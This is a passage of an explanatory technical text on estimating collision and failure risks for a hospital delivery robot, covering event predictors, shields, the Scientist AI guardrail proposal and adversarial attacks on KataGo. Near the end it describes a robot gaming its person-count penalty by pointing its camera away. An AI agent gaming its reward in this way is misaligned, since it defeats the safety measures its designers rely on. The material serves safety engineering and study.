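| 1 | Near to collision | 1 | Near: 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1 |
| 2 | Far to near | 0.1 | Far: 0 + 0.1 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.01 |
| 2 | Near to clear | 0 | Near: 0.1 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.09 |

The second run ended safely, but the estimate for "far" still rose during it because the robot passed through a state from which it had collided before. This estimate is exactly right after two runs only by luck. The estimate for "near" is almost twice the true value, and another collision would double it. With the step size α fixed at 0.1, it would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is as large as the probability itself. The step size therefore has to shrink as data accumulate.

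The engineers could instead move every estimate towards the final outcome of its run, which is called the Monte Carlo method. Temporal-difference learning can use the data better when different routes lead through the same states. Suppose the robot has made 1,000 runs from "far" and has also come near people 2,000 times on other routes. Estimating the probability of 0.01 from the outcomes of the 1,000 runs alone gives a standard error of about 0.003. Temporal-difference learning can use the close encounters from all the routes, 2,200 in total, which reduces the standard error to about 0.001. Combining them works only if the encounters are alike. If people on the other routes are quicker to step aside, the combined estimate will be too low.

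A real robot receives camera images, not states labelled "far" and "near", so its event predictor has to be a neural network. The engineers can attach it to the agent's latent state and use the predictor's errors to adjust the whole network. The loss then includes a term for collisions, which makes the network more likely to keep information about people that it could discard if it were trained only on delivery rewards. But this may also change how the robot drives. If the engineers use the errors to adjust only the predictor, the driving stays the same, but the predictor can use only the information already in the latent state. A separate network that takes camera images or an object list as input avoids both problems but requires more computation.

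### General value functions

A general value function predicts the future total of any quantity the designers choose, with that quantity taking the place of the reward. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, credit the idea to work by Sutton and colleagues in 2011. The quantity can be any bounded function o(s, a, s′) of the state, the action and the next state:

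Q_o(s, a) = E[o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + … | s, a, then π]

In the collision predictor, o is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, γ is 1, and a collision ends the run. One robot can have many such predictors, for emergency braking, a flat battery or the number of people it will pass within a metre. Each needs a program that recognises the outcome during training. Recognising the outcome is easy in a simulator, but in a real corridor the engineers need a contact sensor or someone to label the recordings.

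A single total does not show when an event will happen. Temporal policy decomposition, which Ruggeri and colleagues propose, gives a separate prediction for each future step. Let pₖ be the probability of a collision within k steps. The probability of a collision at exactly step k is pₖ − pₖ₋₁. From "far", p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 0.01, so a collision within two steps can only happen at the second. An event such as a traffic delay can happen several times in one run. Adding up its probability at each step gives the expected number of delays, which can be greater than 1.

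The method learns these numbers by keeping one estimate for each horizon. After each step, it moves the estimate for k steps towards the observed outcome plus the estimate for k − 1 steps from the next state, with the next action drawn from the policy under study. The robot can therefore collect data while following a more exploratory policy. Ruggeri and colleagues proved that, with a table of states, the estimates converge to the correct values if every combination of state and action keeps occurring and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

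They tested the method on a simulated taxi that had to fetch a passenger and reach a destination before it ran out of fuel. Each move used one unit of fuel and had a 10 per cent chance of leaving the taxi stuck in traffic. They trained a near-optimal policy and then a predictor for each of six events. With 10 units of fuel, the predictors estimated that the taxi would most likely drop off the passenger around step 10. With 9 units, the predictors estimated that it would refuel first and drop off the passenger between about steps 23 and 29. In another state, the predictors estimated that the policy's preferred move had about a 50 per cent chance of leaving the taxi without fuel at step 6. A single value would not have revealed this risk.

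The game was small enough for Ruggeri and colleagues to compute the exact probabilities and compare the estimates with them. For running out of fuel, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.002 for the actions the policy chose and 0.003 for the others, but the largest errors averaged 0.17 and 0.34, respectively. The typical error is probably so small partly because the taxi has almost no chance of running out of fuel at most steps. The largest errors matter most at risky moments and for actions the policy seldom chooses, because a program that decides whether to block an action needs good predictions in those cases.

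The errors were mainly underestimates. All the estimates started at zero, and an estimate that was too low for a short horizon lowered those for longer horizons too. For collisions, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Engineers could start the collision estimates at 1 instead, so that the estimated risk in an unfamiliar situation stays high until data bring it down.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

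*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) applied temporal-difference learning to much larger systems, vision-language-action models. These are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Throughout each run, the predictor estimated the probability that the robot would succeed at its task.

They scored each forecast with the Brier score. If success has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

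p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the forecast f equals the probability of success p. The value function for a reward of 1 on success also equals p, so a predictor that minimises the Brier score has learned the value function. Methods for learning value functions can therefore also produce calibrated forecasts.

An earlier method, SAFE, trains the forecast at every step to match the final outcome. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead trained each forecast to match the next one, and only the last to match the outcome. They took the next forecast from a slightly older copy of the predictor to keep training stable. The table gives Brier scores on tasks absent from the predictors' training data. Some predictors took the robot model's activations as input, and others took only the probabilities it assigned to its actions.

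| Robot model and setting | Activations, final outcome | Activations, next forecast | Action probabilities, final outcome | Action probabilities, next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| π₀-FAST, simulation | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.158 | 0.141 |
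| π₀-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.243 | 0.228 |
| π₀, simulation | 0.172 | 0.097 | – | – |

Training on the next forecast gave a better score in ten of the eleven comparisons. On the Franka arm, half of the recorded runs of each task succeeded, so a predictor that always output 0.5 would score 0.25. SAFE did worse than that, and the new method did only a little better.

The action probabilities were useful only after this training. A forecast taken directly from the highest action probabilities had an error of 0.390 for OpenVLA in simulation, about twice that of the trained predictor. Uncertainty about an action is often unrelated to success. For example, a robot that has learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random on the way to an object will be uncertain whether to open or close its gripper, but the choice doesn't matter until it reaches the object.

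A predictor trained on OpenVLA in simulation failed on OpenVLA with the WidowX arm. Its Brier score was 0.413, and it ranked successful runs above failed ones only slightly more often than chance. The hospital will therefore probably need to train a new event predictor for each new type of robot. The robot models in these tests also fail often, so the results do not show whether the method can estimate a risk of one in a thousand.

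### A probability for one policy

Suppose the engineers retrain the robot to drive faster, and the risk from "near" rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The risk from "far" is now 0.03, but the event predictor will keep returning 0.01 until it learns from new runs. Old data can help if they include the actions the new policy takes. If the robot has never driven fast near people, the engineers need a simulator or a test track with dummies.

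Using the predictions to control the robot also changes its policy. Suppose the robot stops whenever the predicted collision probability exceeds 0.02. It now stops at every close encounter, so collisions become very rare, and a predictor that keeps learning from these runs will gradually lower its estimate for "near". Once the estimate falls below 0.02, the robot will start driving on again. The engineers can prevent this by keeping separate estimates for "near, then drive on" and "near, then stop", so that runs in which the robot stopped don't change the estimate for driving on.

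Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used their predictor to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA proposed ten actions, a simulator carried out each one, and the robot took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. The robot succeeded in 55 per cent of runs on three unfamiliar tasks, more often than with OpenVLA alone. But the predictor had learned from runs of the original policy, so its forecasts may not be calibrated for the improved policy.

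### When no collision has happened yet

A well-designed robot may finish its trials without a collision, but this does not show that its risk is zero. If each run has a collision probability of p, the chance of N safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about e^(−pN) for small p. This falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. After N runs without a collision, a collision probability of up to about 3/N per run is compatible with the data at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

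Three hundred safe runs from "far" would rule out a risk much above 1 per cent, and a hospital that tolerates one contact in a thousand runs would need about 3,000 safe runs. The rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the policy and conditions stay the same, so the count has to restart after each retraining. Only about 600 of the 3,000 runs would bring the robot near anyone. The engineers could save time by staging 600 close encounters instead, as long as the people in them behave like patients and visitors.

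The event predictor has the same problem. If its estimates start at zero and no collision ever occurs, every target is zero and the estimates never change. Training it to predict a more common warning sign, such as emergency braking, gives it something to learn from, but someone still has to find out how often emergency braking ends in a collision.

### Calculating the probability from a model

An explicit world model lists the states, says which of them count as collisions, and gives the probability of each transition. MuZero's learned model would not do, because nothing in its latent states marks a collision. A program can then work backwards from the end of the run:

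```
P(collision) = 1
P(clear)     = 0
P(near)      = 0.05 × P(collision) + 0.95 × P(clear) = 0.05
P(far)       = 0.2 × P(near) + 0.8 × P(clear)        = 0.01
```

The engineers need no trials once they know the transition probabilities. If they make the robot slow down near people, and this lowers the risk from "near" to 0.01, they change one line and get 0.002 for "far". Ruggeri and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities for their taxi this way, but they point out that the method becomes impractical with very many states.

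A program can instead simulate many runs and count the collisions. With 10,000 simulated runs from "far", the standard error is about 0.001, or a tenth of the collision probability. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk with the same relative precision would take about 100 million runs. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by starting more of them in dangerous states and multiplying the results by the chance of reaching those states.

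### Models written by people and by language models

Engineers can write part of the model from the laws of motion. Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and slows down by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 0.5 metres before it brakes and another 0.5 metres while braking, so it cannot avoid someone who steps out and stands still less than a metre ahead. The engineers cannot work out from these laws how often people do this, so they have to estimate it from recordings of the corridor.

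Writing such a program by hand takes time, and a language model can do much of the work. It receives a description of the task and some recorded transitions and writes a function that returns the next state. The engineers run the function on other recordings, and the language model revises it wherever it fails. Researchers have produced simulators of board games and small grid worlds in this way. For the robot, the program might be:

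```
function next_state(state, action):
    if state is "far":
        return "near" with probability 0.2, otherwise "clear"
    if state is "near" and action is "drive on":
        return "collision" with probability 0.05, otherwise "clear"
    if state is "near" and action is "stop":
        return "clear"
```

An engineer who reads this can see that the last line mistakenly rules out anyone walking into a stationary robot. The same mistake would be very hard to find in a neural network's weights.

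A language model's probabilities may be guesses, so the engineers have to check them against data. If the robot has collided in 5 of 100 close encounters, the probability of these results is 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁹⁵ under a program that sets the collision risk at 0.05, and 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁹⁵ under one that sets it at 0.01. The first probability is about 62 times the second, which is good evidence for the higher risk.

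Code works best when there are few rules and the state is easy to describe. A program that moves people around a floor plan can be short, but one that generates the camera images the policy needs as input would be very long. The engineers could avoid this by using a policy that takes a list of objects as input, which the program can produce directly.

### Small errors over many steps

A model can be nearly right about each step and still give a very wrong probability for a long sequence of steps. Suppose the true risk is one in 10,000 per step, and the model gives six in 10,000. A test of single-step predictions would hardly reveal the difference. Over 500 steps, a little more than four minutes of driving, the true risk is 4.9 per cent, but the model's estimate is 26 per cent.

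Errors in position can also accumulate. If the model moves a pedestrian 2 centimetres too far to the left at each step, she is 40 centimetres out of place after 20 steps, and the model may predict a near miss instead of a collision. Ruggeri and colleagues give this as a reason to learn the probability for each future step directly. But their estimate for each horizon depends on the estimate for the horizon before it, and the underestimates in the taxi experiment spread this way. Training on final outcomes keeps errors from spreading between horizons, but each estimate then depends more on chance events in the recorded runs.

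### Shields that block risky actions

A shield is a program between the policy and the motors that blocks any action whose probability of harm is too high. It can get that probability from an event predictor or a world model. Suppose a robot is near a person, and driving on has a collision risk of 0.05, slowing down 0.01 and stopping 0.001. With a limit of 0.02, the shield blocks driving on and lets the policy choose between the other two. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield still has to allow one, usually the least risky.

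The risk also depends on whether the calculation includes the shield. At "far", the estimated risk for the unshielded robot is 0.01. If the shield makes the robot stop at every close encounter, the real risk is 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002. A shield with a limit of 0.005 that used the unshielded estimate would stop the robot at "far" unnecessarily, and the robot might never get down the corridor.

A limit on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. Twenty actions that each add a risk of 0.01 lead to a collision 18 per cent of the time. The engineers can instead set a limit for the whole delivery and count the risk of each action towards it, though a robot that reaches the limit may have to wait for help.

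Some shields come with a statistical guarantee. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use successful runs to set the threshold for stopping a run, so that a new successful run has only a small, chosen probability of being stopped by mistake. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the shield will stop a run that is going to fail.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails for language-model agents, varying how much the guardrails relied on a world model's predictions. Safety did not improve steadily as this reliance increased. Using predictions to block actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments. This blocking also required much more computation and could reduce the number of tasks the agents completed.

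### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building Scientist AI, a general estimator of event probabilities that would have no goals of its own and could check the actions of any AI agent. It would combine an explicit world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with a neural network that answers questions by giving probabilities.

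The system would consider many theories at once, weighting each in proportion to how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a factor that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. Suppose the two programs from the earlier comparison are the only theories, and the one with a risk of 0.05 is 4 bits longer. It fits the data 62 times better but starts with a sixteenth of the other's weight, so it ends up with about 80 per cent of the total. The risk from "near" is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.04.

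Averaging matters most when a less likely theory predicts serious harm. An ordinary network may settle on one of several theories that fit its data equally well, and if an action is safe under that theory, the network will be overconfident. The average includes some of the risk that the other theories predict.

Considering every possible theory would take too long, so the second network would learn to approximate the average from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues argue that this would need less real data than training a network directly on questions and answers. They compare it to Go, whose rules fit on a page but which takes a large network to play well. That network can learn from games that a computer generates from the rules. They acknowledge that researchers have tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields. The system could also miss an important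 theory, and nobody could detect the omission from the average.

Scientist AI would also distinguish between "someone wrote that the corridor is empty" and "the corridor is empty". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training data that records most text as claims by particular people. The system would have to estimate whether each claim is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the person made it. This is meant to produce the direct translator from the vault example instead of a simulator of human opinion. The paper specifies what the program that sorts text in this way must achieve but does not supply one, and it describes the problem of eliciting latent knowledge as only partly solved.

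The proposed system would learn from a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. If developers instead kept whichever version forecast most accurately once deployed, they might select one whose forecasts come true because they influence people. The proposed system could still predict what would happen if it gave a certain answer.

### How the guardrail would work

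The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more. For the robot near a person, the safe alternative is waiting. Driving on instead raises the risk of harm from 0.001 to 0.05, which increases the log-odds by about 4.0.

For small risks, this rule depends on the factor by which an action multiplies the risk. Raising a risk from one in a million to two in a million adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. A strict limit would therefore block some actions that add very little risk. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which can be false, for example when a robot is blocking a fire exit.

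The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous system, meaning one that would cause too much extra harm even with the guardrail. It sorts all possible systems by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous systems at any level of loss before training, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. The chance of producing a dangerous system is then at most C × R.

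The proof is a few lines long, and the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, and R to be small because a serious catastrophe would require many separate underestimates of risk that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to make 100 mistakes about each user. If 1 per cent of systems would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000).

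Mistakes by a single network are often not independent. A system that has not learned that some patients cannot step aside will underestimate the risk every time it meets such a patient. The theorem does not assume independence, but neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice, so this example gives little idea of their real size. Bengio and colleagues also exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A robot can injure someone after a single underestimate, so the theorem does not protect the hospital against an ordinary collision.

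*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that a guardrail cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the guardrail is just as capable, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI. This is a serious problem for a guardrail meant to control very capable agents, but it matters less for a delivery robot, whose guardrail only has to forecast collisions.

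Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI works. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. The Canadian and German governments have since committed 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

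### Choosing between a predictor and a model

For a common event in a complicated setting, an event predictor is usually the better choice. It can learn from camera images and does not need a description of how people move. If the robot brakes hard in one run out of ten, 1,000 runs contain about 100 examples, and the engineers can train a useful predictor from them without knowing why the robot braked each time.

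An explicit model has a large advantage when the event is rare. Suppose the robot comes near someone in a fifth of its runs and collides with them in one in 10,000 such encounters. After 10,000 runs, there is still an 82 per cent chance that no collision has happened, so an event predictor would probably have no collisions to learn from. With a model, the engineers can break a collision down into more common steps. If people step out in front of the robot in one close encounter in 100, and the robot fails to stop in one in 100 of those cases, the engineers can measure both rates in a reasonable time and multiply them.

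This works only if the model includes every important way a collision can happen. A model that omits loose wheels gives zero probability to accidents caused by them, however many runs it simulates. An event predictor doesn't need a list of causes, but it can predict such accidents only if its data include them or their warning signs.

A model is also more convenient if the engineers expect to change the policy often, because they can recalculate the risk before using the new version around patients. They still need data on any new kind of action, such as driving faster or reversing. If a safety inspector asks why the risk is 0.01, the engineers can point to the 0.2 and the 0.05 and show where each came from. An event predictor gives only the final number, although predictions for separate steps show when the danger is greatest.

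The hospital can also use both the model and an event predictor. The engineers can train the predictor on millions of simulated runs, then continue its training on real ones. The simulated runs provide examples of rare collisions, and the resulting predictor is fast enough to run on the robot. However, it will repeat the model's errors about any event too rare to appear in the real data. For more common events, such as emergency braking, the engineers can train a second predictor on real runs alone and compare its estimates with the model's. If the model gives a 1 per cent chance of emergency braking and the second predictor gives 3 per cent after thousands of runs, the model probably omits something, and the engineers should look for it before they trust the model's figure for collisions.

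## Checking the functions before relying on them

Engineers can run the same four checks on a person count or an event probability, whether it comes from a probe, an object list or an added output. They test its accuracy on cases outside its training data, its calibration, its performance in unfamiliar situations and whether the agent's behaviour depends on it. They repeat all four after every retraining. The early checks take the least work, so a bad function may fail before anyone has put much effort into it.

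The Go program KataGo is a useful case because its network has both kinds of output built in, and researchers have worked hard to find positions where those outputs are wrong.

### KataGo's estimates of winning and ownership

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and they capture stones by surrounding them. At the end, each player's score is the number of points they occupy or surround. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how the program KataGo learned from 4.2 million games against itself. KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations and evaluating them with its neural network.

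One of KataGo's outputs estimates the chance of winning from the current position. This is an event probability for games in which KataGo plays both sides. Another output estimates who will own each point at the end, from −1 (certainly the opponent) to 1 (certainly the player to move). An ownership of o means the player to move has a (1 + o)/2 chance of owning the point, so 0.8 means 90 per cent. Adding up these chances over the board gives the expected number of points that player will own, just as adding up a probe's probabilities over locations gives an expected number of people.

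The ownership output has its own term in the loss:

−w Σₗ Σₚ o(l, p) log ô(l, p)

Here o(l, p) is 1 if player p owns point l when the game ends, 0 if the other player does, and 0.5 if they share it. ô is the network's prediction of o(l, p), and w is 1.5 divided by the number of points on the board. KataGo plays its training games to the end instead of resigning, so getting these labels from each game takes little extra work.

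Wu added the output to speed up learning. The ownership labels show which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone doesn't show. In shorter test runs without the ownership and score outputs, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The delivery robot might also learn faster with an output for people, if people affect its rewards.

### Accuracy on held-out cases

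The engineers test a person count by comparing it with the true number on days and in corridors not used in training. If the count is right about 90 per cent of the time, they need roughly 400 separate encounters to measure that rate to within 3 percentage points. They should also list the errors by the true number of people, because a counter that is right for one or two people but returns four when there are six could have high overall accuracy in a hospital where crowds are rare.

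The test needs a reliable source of true answers. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles for which a solver can calculate the exact score and the best moves. For the robot, a simulator can supply the true count.

Checking that a function's output is stable is easier than checking that it is correct, but it proves less, because a function can return the same wrong answer every time. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo's ownership estimates to measure the tension in a position, and recalculated the measure with between 20 and 200 search steps. The overall pattern hardly changed, so the measure is repeatable.

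### Calibration by group and by size of risk

A function can match the overall frequency and still be badly wrong for some people. Suppose it returns 1 per cent for every close encounter, and contact does follow in 1 per cent of them. The true risk might be 0.5 per cent for nine people in ten and 5.5 per cent for the rest, who use wheelchairs. The average is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1 per cent. The engineers should therefore calculate the calibration error and the Brier score separately for each group. They should do the same for each range of forecasts, because the forecasts may be accurate for risks near 10 per cent but far too low for risks near 0.1 per cent.

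Suppose they want to test whether the true risk is 2 per cent when the function forecasts 1 per cent. In 1,000 encounters with that forecast, they would expect 10 contacts if it is right and 20 if the risk is double. They could reject the function if they saw 16 or more contacts. This test would reject a correct function about 5 per cent of the time and one that understated the risk by half about 85 per cent of the time.

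Measuring the rate precisely takes more cases. For a true rate p and a margin of error m, the number needed for 95 per cent confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p = 0.01 and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000004, or about 9,500 encounters.

These numbers apply to each group. If one encounter in ten involves a wheelchair, the engineers need 10,000 ordinary encounters to get 1,000 with wheelchairs, so they will probably have to use a simulator or stage encounters with dummies. Large errors take fewer encounters to detect. If the true risk for wheelchair users is 5.5 per cent, 100 encounters with them will produce four or more contacts about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent if the forecast of 1 per cent is right.

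A Go program that learns by playing against itself estimates what would happen if both sides continued at its own standard, so its forecasts may be wrong for games with a human player. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the top-ranked player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in July 2026. His estimated chance of winning was 99 per cent at the start of the third game, which he won. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) reports that it had also briefly passed 99 per cent in the first game, before he made a serious mistake and lost. Three games are too few to measure how far such estimates are off for a human.

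### Unfamiliar situations

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These attackers played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. The first attacker got KataGo to end games too early. The researchers blocked that method and trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training the second attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

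The second attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, it lost 72 per cent of 50 games. But the attacker loses to amateurs, because it is good only at exploiting this weakness.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless. If KataGo always forecast 0.99 and lost 97 per cent of the games, its Brier score would be about 0.95, close to the worst possible. But if only one test game in a thousand were of this kind, these games would add less than 0.001 to the overall score.

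Ownership estimates can fail on the same positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues added an ownership output to two of their own networks and tested them on 24 of the attacker's games. The conventional network had a mean squared error of 2.58 on the rings. True ownership there is 1 or −1, so always returning 0 would give an error of 1. The other network included transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly. Its error was much lower, at 1.07, but still no better than always returning 0.

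KataGo's creator, David Wu, gives a likely explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it surrounds two separate empty spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Players tell real eyes from false ones with a rule of thumb about the neighbouring corner points, but this rule can fail when a group forms a ring. Rings are rare in games KataGo plays against itself, so the network applies patterns from ordinary groups to them. People usually understand the exception after a few examples.

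Randomly chosen test cases can miss a problem like this, no matter how many there are. The engineers have to search for failures, and how hard they search matters more than the size of the test set. For the delivery robot, a program could search simulated scenes for contacts to which the event predictor had given a probability below 0.1 per cent. Staff could also try to fool the person count, for example by crouching behind a bed or carrying large boxes.

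### How later defences have fared

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with rings to start 0.08 per cent of its training games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network that used 32 search steps, and 119 of 2,050 games, or 5.8 per cent, against the same network without search. The 50-game result is limited evidence, since an attacker with a 5.8 per cent win rate would lose all 50 about one time in 20. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the new network with 4,096 search steps.

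*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own method of adding positions with rings, which its developers had by then expanded. The second alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, to test whether the conventional design caused the weakness. The table gives the results of new attacks on each defence, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

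| Defence | Search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used rings, but the researchers also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The attacker that used it won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network with 512 search steps. Training this attacker took 6 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

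The defences worked against the attacks they were designed for. After each round of the second defence, KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers if it could search a little. An engineer who repairs a function therefore needs to search for failures again, because testing it only on the cases that prompted the repair will give encouraging results, as it did when Uber simulated the Tempe crash.

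The network with transformer blocks from Ju and colleagues reduced the original attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 per cent over 720 games that began from positions with rings. It has not yet been tested against an attacker trained to beat it, which would probably do better. In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that added examples have corrected most of KataGo's errors on rings, but that the underlying problem is unsolved because there are too many possible combinations to cover.

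### Whether behaviour depends on the function

An accurate function may have no effect on what the agent does, which matters if the engineers want to use it to explain or change the robot's behaviour.

KataGo's outputs differ in whether they affect its choice of moves. Its search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning. It also gives some weight to the predicted score, up to 0.5 in either direction (later 0.4), compared with 1 for a win or a loss. An appendix by Wu describes this use of the score, so Wang and colleagues are not quite right that the additional outputs play no part in choosing moves. The calculation does not use the ownership estimates. Training on ownership has shaped the parts of the network that all the outputs share, but editing the finished ownership map would not change KataGo's next move.

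The engineers can test whether the robot depends on a count with the same kind of intervention they used for probes. The function fails the test if changing the count doesn't affect the robot's behaviour, or if random changes of the same size affect it just as much. If the intended change slows the robot in 80 per cent of trials and a random change slows it in 30 per cent, 20 trials of each are usually enough to show the difference. If the rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the engineers need nearly 400 of each.

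### Choosing the action with the lowest estimate

Even if nobody in the hospital is trying to defeat the robot, a planner that compares many actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to choose actions whose risk the function underestimates.

Suppose the planner compares 100 actions, each with a true risk of 5 per cent. The estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The lowest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest estimate averages about 2.5 per cent. The planner picks the action with the lowest estimate, but the true risk of that action is 5 per cent, about twice the estimate.

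The problem grows with the number of actions. The lowest estimate averages about 3.5 per cent for 10 actions and 1.8 per cent for 1,000. A shield that blocks every action with an estimated risk above 3 per cent should block all 100 actions in the example, but at least one gets through about 90 per cent of the time.

The earlier checks could easily miss this because the typical error is only 0.8 percentage points and fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates are below 2.5 per cent. A test on randomly chosen actions would contain very few of the estimates that the planner relies on.

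One remedy is to move each estimate towards the average. The right amount depends on the size of the errors and the spread of the true risks, which engineers need extra data to estimate. If the true risks have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point around 5 per cent, the same as the errors, the best correction halves each estimate's distance from the average, so 2.5 becomes 3.75 per cent. In the example, where the true risks are equal, every estimate should move all the way to 5 per cent. Applying the same correction to every action leaves their order unchanged, so the planner makes the same choice but with a more accurate estimate of its risk.

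The engineers could instead train a second function on separate data and use it to re-estimate the risk of the chosen action. If its errors are independent of the first function's, its estimate will average 5 per cent. But splitting a fixed amount of data in half typically raises the standard deviation of each function's errors from 1 to about 1.4 percentage points. The second function also won't help if both are wrong for the same reason, such as a lack of wheelchairs in the training data.

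Considering fewer actions reduces the error too, but the planner may then miss one that really is safer. Whichever remedy the engineers choose, they should repeat the calibration test on the actions the planner picks. In 1,000 simulated cases with an estimate of 2.5 per cent, they would expect 25 contacts if the estimate is right and 50 if the risk is 5 per cent.

### When a low count earns a reward

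If the agent's reward depends on the person count, the agent can gain by changing the counter's input. Suppose a robot has a movable camera, and the designers subtract 0.1 from its reward at every step for each person it counts nearby, so that it learns to avoid crowds. Passing three people in a corridor takes 20 steps, which reduces its reward by 0.1 × 3 × 20 = 6. If it waits 30 steps for them to leave, it loses 3 in ordinary time penalties. If it points its camera at the ceiling and navigates with its distance sensors, it can pass them without any penalty for people.

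The counter is correct about the image, since there are no people on the ceiling. It would still pass every accuracy test on ordinary images. The engineers can detect the failure only by comparing the count with the true number of people while the trained robot is driving.

A fixed camera in the corridor would prevent this trick, but the hospital would have to pay for it and protect the privacy of the people it records. The robot might also learn to prefer corridors without cameras. Another remedy is to calculate the training reward from the simulator's record of where everyone is. This removes the benefit of looking away, but it works only in the simulator.

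The function should return the expected number of people given everything the robot has observed, including anyone it saw a moment ago. If the probabilities it uses are correct, looking away can't reduce the expected count on average. If the function instead added the average number of people for any area the robot can't see, and that average were 1.6, looking away from three people would reduce the count from 3 to 1.6 rather than to zero. Keeping track of people out of view takes more computation than adding an average, and the robot will sometimes wait for people who have already left.

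### After retraining

The results of these checks apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Wang and colleagues found that an attacker trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, and that an attacker that beat the latest version did poorly against the early one. The versions had different weaknesses, so an old version passing a test is only weak evidence that a new version would pass it.

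The meaning of an output can also shift between training runs. KataGo, for example, predicts the final score, which people often read as the current lead. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, someone planning to replace that output writes that different training runs seem to play slightly more aggressively or cautiously. These small differences add up over a whole game and change the predicted score.

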